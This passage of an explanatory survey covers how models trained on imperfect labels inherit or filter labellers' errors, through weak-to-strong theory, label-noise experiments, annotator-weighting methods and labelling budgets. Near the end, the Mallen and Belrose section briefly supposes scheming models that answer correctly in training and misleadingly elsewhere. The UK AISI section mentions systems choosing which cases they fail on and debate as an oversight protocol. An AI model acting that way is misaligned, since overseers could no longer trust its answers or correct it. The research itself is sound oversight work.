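| All | 100% | 0.85 × 0.073 + 0.15 × 1.105 ≈ 0.228 |

A head start of 20 bits makes the truth hypothesis about a million times more likely at the outset, but about 88 labels (20/0.228) are enough to cancel it. About 13 of those labels would concern hard cases, and these would supply nearly three quarters of the evidence. Canceling a trillion-to-one head start would take only about twice as many labels.

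This toy model leaves out a lot. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters in small steps and often stops early, so it may not behave like exact updating between two hypotheses. The labeller hypothesis also already contains the list of hard cases and the rate at which labellers fail on them. A model that had to learn those facts from the labels would need more than 88 of them.

The choice of hypotheses matters even more. Under a third hypothesis, the truth could determine the labels, with 5% errors on ordinary cases and 70% on hard ones. This predicts the labels exactly as well as the labeller hypothesis, so no number of labels would overturn an initial preference for it over the labeller hypothesis. But the baseline gives the model no way to use it, because fine-tuning rewards output that matches the label. A model that had learned both the truth and the labellers' weaknesses would still do best by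 giving the labellers' answer.

### Errors that a student cannot copy

All of these learners can fit any pattern in the labels, but a real model cannot, and this limit can help it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proposes this as the reason that large models outperformed the small models that labelled their training data in experiments by Burns and colleagues. The large model, or student, does not learn the part of its supervisor's error that it cannot represent.

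Their main theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. Pretraining gives the student a fixed set of features, and fine-tuning only chooses how to combine them. Each combination is a function. Training on the supervisor's labels selects the function closest to those labels, called the projection of the labels onto the set of possible functions.

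A picture makes the result easy to see. Let a tabletop stand for the functions that the student can represent, with the truth as a point on the table and the supervisor's labels as a point in the air above it. The student settles on the point of the table directly below the labels. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels it trained on. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is 1. The theorem also covers curved sets as long as they are convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is in the set too. In that case the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

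Charikar and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on predicting physical properties of molecules, and the gain was usually very close to the misfit. The match was looser on one molecular dataset, where they trained the same strong model on labels from each of eight weak models. The student's error exceeded the predicted value in all eight cases, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of a little over 1. This can happen because the exact theorem assumes that the student can represent the true function. The student with the lowest predicted error still had the lowest actual error of the eight.

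A developer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, but a large misfit can mean that the student either gained or lost accuracy. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the strong and weak models, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one and so became the weaker model.

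A student trained on human labels inherits a mistaken belief, such as "antibiotics cure colds", in full if its features can represent that belief. A base model trained on human writing can probably represent most human errors. Better features let the student learn more of the labellers' mistakes as well as more of the truth.

### Other limits that filter errors

Several later papers relax the conditions of this theorem. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification with cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use to train language models. The extension still requires either a convex set of functions or a student that blends the predictions of several strong models. The blended student adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

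Xu and colleagues (2025) do not use the projection in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*. In their result, the student improves on its supervisor if the student's predictions are close to the average over all the supervisors that might have produced it. Averaging cancels mistakes peculiar to one supervisor, but it would not cancel a misconception that all of them share.

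Stopping training at the right time can also filter out a supervisor's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the output layer learns. The supervisor is a narrow network and the student is an infinitely wide one. The student learns the true pattern sooner than it learns the supervisor's mistakes, so a well-timed stop keeps the pattern and leaves out most of the mistakes. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, but never below the square. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, for instance, the student's can fall to about 0.0001. A student that trains indefinitely ends up reproducing its supervisor.

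This large improvement requires a supervisor whose only limitation is its small size and a target that the student learns at a single speed. A target with several components may need a different stopping time for each. The result also depends on the unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, though simulations support it.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the filtering of label noise to the structure of the data. Examples vary a lot along some directions and little along others, and gradient training learns the high-variance directions much faster. A student can therefore damp the noise that its supervisor picked up during training. This effect, called spectral filtering, requires the supervisor's error to consist largely of such noise. It does not remove the error caused by the mismatch between the two models' features,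 which the paper counts separately.

More labels are not always better. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student and a supervisor with identical features and training, and without early stopping. A student that sees only a limited number of the supervisor's labels does not have enough information to copy it exactly. The student can do better than the supervisor if it has enough labels to learn the true pattern but not so many that it inherits the supervisor's noise.

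The size of the useful range depends on the noise and on how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi assume this falloff follows a power law. In some settings the useful range has no upper limit within the values they study, and in others there are two separate useful ranges. When they give the student more features than its supervisor, the filtering comes from whichever is scarcer, labels or features. They also cite large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which language models trained on another model's output eventually lost their advantage over it as the number of examples grew.

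In most of these results, the student improves because something stops it from fitting the labels perfectly. This is a reason to doubt that the baseline will get better with scale, since larger models, longer training and more labels can each remove a constraint that kept the student from learning the labels' errors.

### Why accurate supervisors can be poor teachers

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the most complete account of what a student inherits. It drops the assumption that the student can represent the whole truth, and it allows several supervisors at once.

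Write the truth as f and a supervisor's labels as f + e, where e is the supervisor's error. Split both into a part that the student can represent, marked P, and a part at right angles to it that the student cannot represent, marked Q. Training on the labels gives the student Pf + Pe. The truth is Pf + Qf, so the student is off by Pe − Qf. These two pieces are at right angles, which means their squares add up:

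student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖²

supervisor's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

Risk here means average squared error, and A = ‖Qf‖² is the error the student would have even after training on gold labels. The student inherits the part Pe of its supervisor's error and filters out the part Qe, so it has lower risk than its supervisor only if ‖Qe‖² is larger than A. If A is zero, the last line is the result of Charikar and colleagues.

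A developer with several supervisors can mix their labels, using a list of weights w that add up to one. For any student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, the exact risk is

R(w) = B + wᵀΓw − 2cᵀw

B is the student's risk after training on gold labels. The matrix Γ measures the size of each supervisor's error and its overlap with the other supervisors' errors, after the student's training has filtered them. The vector c measures how much those errors align with the student's own bias. For the projection described above, c is zero and B equals A.

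Because of the last term, better labels can make a student worse when the training method has a bias of its own. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every label. If the truth is 1, this student answers 0.5 when trained on correct labels and 1 when trained on labels of 2.

Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students of very different accuracy. In Li and Cai's main example, A is 2 and the supervisors' average risk is 5, made up of an error of 4 in one direction and an error of 1 in another. A student that inherits only the error of 1 has a risk of 3, while a student that inherits only the error of 4 has a risk of 6, so training has made things worse. If we know only that the labels have a risk of 5 and A is 2, the student's risk could be anything from 2 to 7. Knowing exactly how the supervisors' errors correlate with one another does not narrow this range.

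### Two worlds that look the same

Li and Cai prove that training many students and comparing them can't show a developer which errors a student inherits unless the developer has some correct answers.

In their example, three independent coin flips, u, z and v, describe each case, and each of them is worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but cannot represent v. Supervisor 1 labels every case 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The truth is ½u + v in world 1 and −(½u + v) in world 2. Working out the average squared errors gives:

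| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Risk of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The cases, the labels, the trained students and all their disagreements are the same in both worlds, so a developer without correct answers could not tell the worlds apart. Yet training on supervisor 1 raises the error by 1 in world 1 and lowers it by 3 in world 2. In both worlds the student discards the supervisor's use of v, which was right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so it doesn't show whether training raises or lowers the error.

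Any method that decides without correct answers whether training will help must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Unlimited unlabelled data does not change this, because all the labels stay the same if we change the truth and change every supervisor's error by the opposite amount. Comparing supervisors can show how their errors differ but not what error they share, and shared errors matter most for human labellers.

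### What clean labels cost

Clean labels, which are correct apart from random noise, can resolve this ambiguity, and a few may be enough. In the example, the developer only has to learn whether v counts for or against the true answer. The developer can find out by checking whether the student or the supervisor is closer to the truth in some cases where they disagree.

With m supervisors, choosing the best weights requires at most m − 1 such facts, however many parameters the student has. Li and Cai prove that n clean labels are enough to bring the student's expected risk within V(m − 1)/n of the risk of the best possible mix, where V is an upper limit on the average squared value of the clean labels. With five supervisors, V = 1 and 400 clean labels, this expected gap is at most 0.01. They also prove a worst-case lower bound of the same order, so no other method of choosing the weights could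 do much better in general.

The number of clean labels needed to decide whether training helps grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all such decisions depended on the same unknown fact, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough to get every decision right in 90% of trials, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When the decisions depended on unrelated facts, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

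Extra knowledge about the supervisors reduces how much other information the developer needs. If the supervisors are models and the developer has exact equations for how their training turned the truth into labels, the developer can derive part of the missing information from the labels. Nobody has such equations for human labellers.

Weak labels can also be useful when clean labels are available. They help most when there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the task and the best combination of weak labels is already mostly correct. With enough clean labels, the errors remaining in the weak labels become the bigger problem, and training on the clean labels alone works better.

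These estimates assume that a random sample of clean labels covers the cases that matter. If one type of case makes up 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Li and Cai show that, for this reason, rare cases on which the supervisors go badly wrong can dominate the final error. A researcher with a few hundred clean labels might find that the baseline works on medical answers in general but miss a dangerous mistake about one combination of drugs.

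### From linear students to language models

The exact formulas apply to students that combine fixed features and minimise squared error. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a language model's features, so the model could develop a feature for a labeller's mistake that its original features could not express. It would then learn an error that, under the theory, it would filter out. Choosing settings such as the length of training separately for each set of labels also invalidates the formulas, because the student no longer depends linearly on its labels.

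Some evidence suggests that the theory carries over anyway. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning a large language model is approximately like regression on fixed features. Charikar and colleagues found that the relation between misfit and gain held at least roughly for students outside the scope of their theorem. But Li and Cai's experiments all use artificial data and leave open how often accuracy and teaching value diverge in practice.

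A lower squared error also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", coded as 1, and the supervisor gives it a score of 0.30. A student that gives 0.45 reduces the squared error from 0.49 to about 0.30, but both scores still round to "no". The formulas are therefore more useful for identifying what to measure (the error a student inherits) than for predicting how many verdicts the student will get right.

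### Errors in unknown places

The results so far assume that the student faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, which UK AISI's alignment team points out may be too optimistic. Guarantees in learning theory typically say that a system will succeed on all but a small fraction ε of cases, and they treat those failures as randomly scattered. For safety, the worst case is a capable system that chooses which cases it fails on.

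UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models human judgement by assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which questions these are. This is weaker than assuming that human errors are random, since it allows people to be wrong about the same thing every time.

The choice of distribution matters because a judge can be accurate on one distribution and usually wrong on another. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally face. A judge trained by the baseline that copied all of these errors would still score 99% on normal questions. If a developer then trained another model to win the judge's approval, that model might end up giving mostly the kinds of answers that the judge gets wrong.

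UK AISI's suggested remedy applies to debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may overrule the human's answers on any set of questions making up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would still succeed under any errors of that size. The baseline has no equivalent step, because it accepts each label as given.

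A commenter doubted that many arguments would survive. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops running. Only a tiny share of all possible questions bears on that program, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer and stay within the limit. If that objection holds generally, the protocol would protect against human error by leaving most specific questions unsettled.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. One reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions, which helps only where extra effort leads to better answers. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This second method would base the allowance for human error on how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress, so people might still be wrong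 more often than ε allows.

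## Experiments that vary how wrong the labels are and how many there are

In theory, random errors only increase the number of labels a learner needs, while errors that depend on the content of a case can remain in the learner's answers however many labels it gets. Researchers test both predictions by corrupting a chosen share of the labels in a trusted dataset in a chosen way, then scoring the trained model on examples with uncorrupted labels.

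### A hundred random labels for every correct one

The digit experiment in Davis's dialogue comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies of them with random labels, up to 100 for each correct label. Since there are ten digits, a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance, so at the highest ratio about 11 labels in 101 are correct. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still identified 91% of the test digits, while a network with a single layer identified 40%.

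The experiments on harder tasks used fewer random labels per correct one. With 10 random labels per correct one, a large network sorted photographs into ten kinds of object with 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, a network trained with 5 random labels per correct one had the right category among its five best guesses 70% of the time.

The network needed more labels when a larger share of them were random. To read 90% of digits correctly, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total therefore rose from about 22,000 labels to about 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to the factor of about 21 expected in theory. The correct digit's lead over any wrong one falls from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, a factor of 4.6, and the number of labels needed should grow with the square of that factor.

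Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy also held up when some wrong digits were used as labels more often than others, as long as the right digit kept a small lead over the most common wrong one. It hardly mattered whether that wrong digit looked like the right one.

However, every image of a given digit had the same chance of receiving each wrong label, so the experiment doesn't cover errors that are more likely for some images of a digit than for others. The researchers also tried four learning rates at each dose and kept the one that performed best, which requires trustworthy test labels that a developer may lack.

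### Errors borrowed from real annotators

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) varied the share of wrong labels using errors that people had actually made. They used a set of 1,827 tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech and crowd workers had later done the same. They replaced expert labels with crowd labels where the two disagreed, raising the share of wrong labels from 0 to 20% in steps. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model from Microsoft, on each version and compared the results with those for artificial errors at the same rates.

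With artificial errors, accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high at every error rate, whether all wrong labels were equally likely or some pairs of labels were more likely to be swapped. With the more challenging kinds of human error, accuracy fell steadily as the error rate rose.

When the crowd's majority is often wrong, testing a model against crowd labels can overstate its accuracy. In this experiment, the researchers labelled every word by the crowd's majority vote, which was about 79.5% accurate. The fine-tuned model agreed with 89.3% of the crowd's labels on new tweets but with only 82.0% of the experts'. A developer who had only crowd labels would have seen the 89.3%, even though the model was only about 2.5 points more accurate than the crowd. The same kind of model reached 93.8% when only 5% of its training labels were wrong. If we take that as the ceiling, the PGR is about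 0.17 (2.5/14.3), and it would probably be lower with a ceiling based on fully correct labels.

The same study explains why human errors are harder to find than random ones. A common way to find wrong labels is to rank examples by their loss, which is high when the trained model gives the recorded label a low probability. Random errors have distinctively high losses. Human errors depend on the text, so the model can learn to predict them, and their losses overlap with those of correct labels. When the researchers checked as many of the highest-loss words as there were errors, they found 66% of the errors in a set with 5% human error, but 48% of the crowd majority's errors.

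### Wrong labels in recent fine-tuning experiments

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three language models of different sizes: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. One task was to decide whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers flipped a random 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test reviews:

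| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Typing and grammar mistakes in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point at every level tested, so the drop in accuracy came from the wrong labels.

With unlimited data, none of these flips should have mattered, because the correct label was always in the majority. The losses at 40% probably occurred because the models had too few examples for such a small majority, or trained long enough to memorise the flips. Small differences in the table are not reliable, since Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none. Larger models were also not always more robust to noise. In a question-answering task, the researchers replaced correct answers with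 random ones and measured how much each model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. Llama-2 scored 85.7 with no answers replaced, 79.0 with 20% replaced, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. GPT-2 never lost more than 4 points, although it started from only 35.5.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label errors with plausible ones. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters and picks one of several options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Trained on 2,818 examples, all written and labelled by a language model, it scored 86.9%. Corrupting a random 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, but corrupting 20% lowered the score by 3.4 points, and corrupting 40% lowered it by 8.7. When 20% of the labels were changed to the option that the model most often confused with the correct one, the score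 fell by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as with random errors at the same rate.

Khan and Misri also trained on smaller sets of clean examples, so the harm from label errors can be expressed as an equivalent loss of data. Interpolating between their results suggests that the 2,818 examples with 20% random errors were about as useful as 1,150 clean ones, and those with 20% plausible errors about as useful as 540. These figures are rough because each noisy result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to work out which options the model confused, which may exaggerate the harm.

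Rolnick and colleagues found no such penalty for plausible errors, but they had far more examples of each category. When examples are scarce, wrong labels that all share the same error can outnumber the correct ones within a small group of similar cases. Human errors are likely to be consistent in this way.

A model can also learn the errors of a machine labeller. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a large language model marked the names of people, places and the like in a training text, and the researchers fine-tuned a smaller pretrained model on those labels. They compared the two models' mistakes on new text. When the smaller model missed a name or marked only part of it, the labeller had made an error in the same place about 80% of the time. When the smaller model gave a name the wrong type, the labeller had made an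 error there 55% of the time. Some of this overlap must come from passages that are hard for any model, so it doesn't measure how much the smaller model learned from the labels. Still, the difference between error types suggests that models learn some kinds of labelling error more readily than others.

### What pretraining adds

The best test of pretraining would be to train the same network, with and without pretraining, on the same wrong labels. Khan and Misri made a looser comparison with clean labels, training a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters on the same examples as Laya. Laya was 21.1 points more accurate with 143 examples and 0.9 points more accurate with all 2,818, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Laya was 69.4% accurate before it was trained on any of these examples. Pretraining, along with whatever else went into Laya before the experiment,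 seems to have replaced many labels, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly elicits knowledge that is already there.

A model that needs fewer labels doesn't necessarily resist wrong ones. Chong and colleagues also looked for errors with a much simpler classifier built on word vectors, which are numerical summaries of how people use each word. In the set with 5% human error, the simple classifier found 31% of the errors and the pretrained models found 66%. For the crowd majority's errors, the figures were 44% and 48%. Pretraining helped a great deal with scattered mistakes but very little with mistakes that most annotators shared. Chong and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives "limited robustness to realistic human noise", and that models fine-tuned on systematic errors quickly drift towards them.

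### Learning which annotators to trust

Some methods keep the baseline's labels but add a model of how the errors arise. REALM, from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, needs to know only who gave each label. It assigns every annotator an expertise value β between 0 and 1 and learns these values along with the language model's parameters. The annotator's label is treated as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess among K options:

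P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β)/K

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 3%. If the annotator's β is 0.2, the label moves the model only about 3% as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning (0.006/0.206), compared with about 52% if β is 0.9. An annotator who keeps contradicting the model therefore loses influence, unless the model first learns to give that annotator's labels a higher probability.

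In one test, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning of Flan-T5, a Google language model, reached 84.7% accuracy, and REALM reached 92.4%. Training on gold labels gave 96.3%. The conditions favoured REALM because the researchers had selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

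Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three annotators, one correct 90% of the time and two correct 10% of the time, so that only 37% of the labels were right. On a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, ordinary fine-tuning produced these results:

| Size of Flan-T5 | Trained on gold labels | Trained on the noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million parameters | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| 250 million | 67.7% | 46.3% |
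| 780 million | 77.8% | 26.3% |

The largest model did worst. Reversing every answer of its gold-trained copy would have scored 22%, so it seems to have used its ability to identify the right answers to predict the wrong ones. This is a simple form of labeller imitation, and it was stronger in more capable models. The setting is extreme because most labels were wrong, but the same could happen within a narrow topic where most people hold a false belief.

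REALM raised the largest model's accuracy to 76.5%. This is surprising because the two bad annotators supplied most of the labels and were consistently wrong, whereas the method assumes that unreliable annotators guess. The model's existing knowledge probably determined which annotator's labels it relied on. Accuracy also depended on how fast the expertise values could change. For the middle-sized model, it was 41% when they changed slowly and 66% when they changed quickly. A developer with no reliable labels would have trouble telling which setting worked better.

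REALM still helped when each annotator's mistakes followed a fixed pattern. On riddles with five options, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 50% to 61%, compared with 68% with gold labels. But these annotators made their mistakes on randomly chosen questions. If everyone believes that antibiotics cure colds, no annotator looks less reliable than the others. A single expertise value per person also cannot describe someone who is reliable on most topics but wrong about one.

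### Finding wrong labels in a trained model

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look for errors after training, when the model may have memorised them. A memorised label has a low loss even if it is wrong, so ranking by loss no longer works well. Their method uses gradients, which record how each parameter would have to change for the model to fit a label better. It has four steps:

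1. For each training example, compute the gradient and keep only the relative sizes of the changes. Memorising a label shrinks the gradient but leaves this pattern largely intact.
2. Average the patterns of all examples that carry the same label.
3. For each example, find the other label whose average pattern is the closest match, and recompute the example's pattern as if it had that label.
4. Flag the example if it fits the new label better than the old one.

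The method assumes that a wrongly labelled example lacks the features that most examples with that label share. This works well for photographs. In one set where people had mislabelled 40% of the images, the method was given random pairs of one wrongly and one correctly labelled image, and it rated the wrongly labelled one as more suspicious about 95% of the time, even after the model had memorised almost all the errors. Across 22 image experiments, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average.

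On text the method was much weaker, scoring 72% instead of 95%, where guessing would give 50%. It also tends to miss the errors that matter most here. In a set of photographs with 100 categories, it found 54% of the labels that confused unrelated categories, but only 28% of those that confused related ones. If labellers make the same mistake about every example of some type, those examples share features and help to define the average for the wrong label, so Li and colleagues' method would probably catch even fewer.

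*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a different assumption, that the risk of error depends on the category and not on the individual example, as it did in the digit experiment. Its method estimates how often each category is mistaken for each other category and uses the estimates to correct the labels. This removed about a quarter of the errors on average, in datasets labelled mainly by automated tools.

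Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, instead had several language models relabel the examples without training them on the suspect labels. When the models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Removing or reversing suspect training labels improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. This approach relies on the language models not sharing the annotators' mistakes, which is doubtful for misconceptions that are common in their pretraining text.

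### Spending a budget on good and bad labels

All these methods try to do without trusted labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, instead assumed that a small clean set is often easy to obtain, even when the other labels are badly corrupted. Mallen and Belrose asked how much to spend on each kind of label.

They priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The dollar is an invented unit equal to the cost of one high-quality label, which could be thousands of real dollars for a hard task. The weak labels came from a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained Llama-3 8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. They fine-tuned it first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of high-quality ones, ending each stage when performance on held-back examples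 stopped improving. The labels on those examples counted towards the budget.

Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the money depended on its amount:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. The developer can afford too few good ones to teach the model much, and even the weak ones run out before it has learned all it can from them.
- From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture was best. The weak labels bring the model close to the limit of what they can teach, and the good ones then correct it.
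- From $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels, because there were enough of them to train the model almost fully.

In this experiment, the baseline of buying weak labels alone was the best choice only for a developer who could not afford more than about 64 good labels. The thresholds would be different for other models and tasks, but the pattern changed little when the researchers set the price of a weak label at $0.50 or $0.01. Mixing weak and good labels helped less when the weak labels were better, because they worked well enough on their own.

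Adding a prompt with two worked examples improved the results at most budgets. These are the accuracies for the best mixture, averaged over three of the tasks:

| Budget | Fine-tuning alone | With two examples in the prompt | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

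Using weak labels for the examples in the prompt did no noticeable harm, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a lot. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt helps by making the task more salient to the model. If so, adding one to the baseline takes little effort and doesn't require better labels. Prompting without fine-tuning never exceeded 58%.

With a budget of $257 and 90% weak labels, every ten labels cost $1.90 on average (nine at $0.10 and one at $1), so the money buys about 1,350 labels. Around 1,217 are weak and cost $122, and 135 are good and cost $135. A developer who follows this advice therefore spends slightly more than half the budget on good labels, even though nine labels in ten are weak. The same calculation explains why the recommended share of weak labels in the table is still 30% at $1,025, where the thresholds imply buying none. Those weak labels cost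 only about $42, or 4% of the budget.

Accuracy also depends on which examples get the good labels. With a budget of $257, it rose from 77% to 79% when the researchers bought good labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage. But with this method, the experts can't start labeling until that stage is over. The term that Burns and colleagues added to reward confident predictions did not help at any budget.

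Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 to 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that had already been through further training, reached 92% with about ten. If this trend holds, buying thousands of bad labels makes less sense for stronger models when a few good ones are available. The trend does not help with questions for which nobody can supply a good label.

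Mallen and Belrose did not test whether any mixture gets a model above 99% accuracy, because their tests are not reliable enough to measure it. They also expect their results to apply less well to scheming models, which hide their aims from their developers. For such a model, a rule like "answer correctly in training and misleadingly elsewhere" could be more salient than the honest rule on some kinds of question, and a few hundred good labels might not be enough to distinguish the two rules.

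Yin and colleagues later studied a variation on this trade-off that replaces the weak labels with partial ones. Their experts cannot say which answer is right but can rule out one that is wrong, as a heart specialist might for a question that spans several fields of medicine. They combine many partial labels with a few ordinary ones, both to measure a model's accuracy and to improve an AI system. Suppose each question has four options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. Experts will then rule out a third of the model's wrong answers. If they rule out 10% of all its answers, about 30% are wrong and the model is 70% accurate. At that accuracy, roughly four partial labels give as precise an estimate as one ordinary label. The estimate would be too high if experts mostly ruled out absurd options, because they would miss the model's plausible mistakes.

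## Experiments with a weak model in place of the human

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small language model replaces the human labeller, and a larger model learns from its labels. Researchers can run the experiment quickly on any task with known answers and can choose how far apart the two models are in ability. Burns and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, and later teams have mostly kept to it.

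### The design and its measure

The experiment has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels for half of the training examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a much larger base model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on gold labels to serve as the ceiling. Then score all three models on new examples with gold labels.

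The third step is the baseline in miniature, except that a small model made the labels instead of a person.

A small experiment by Burns and colleagues on classifying photographs shows that PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, can rank models differently from accuracy. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, which named the right category 56.6% of the time. Each student was a simple classifier built on features from DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on unlabeled images.

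| DINO version | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on gold labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1/7.1 ≈ 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6/18.3 ≈ 0.42 |

The ViT-B/8 student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher. So PGR is useful for judging how much of a model's ability the weak labels bring out, but a developer choosing between two models should compare their accuracy.

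### GPT-4 models taught by smaller ones

For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. They tried plain fine-tuning on three kinds of task:

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR of plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes or no, on questions of ethics, common sense, science and so on | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
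| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies people preferred | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Little improvement |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, so they were not simply copying them. But results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human judgements. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

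The gold labels in the reward-modelling experiment are human preferences, so a student with a PGR of 1 would predict human raters as well as a model trained directly on their choices. The experiment therefore tests whether a student can recover human preferences from a small model's poor predictions of them, but not whether it would avoid the raters' own mistakes.

In chess, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. PGR does not show this kind of failure because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before fine-tuning.

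### Decline late in training

With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this decline even though they trained on limited data for a few passes at most. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it was learning the supervisor's systematic errors and could not have been memorising individual labels.

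The researchers measured the damage from training too long by comparing the end of training with the best stopping point, which they needed gold labels to find. On the language tasks, stopping there gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. A developer without gold labels could stop when the student best predicts the supervisor's labels on held-back examples, but this recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. On reward modelling, stopping at the best point raised PGR by about 5 points. Zeinalpour and Najafi mathematically derive a similar decline as the number of labels, rather than training time, increases.

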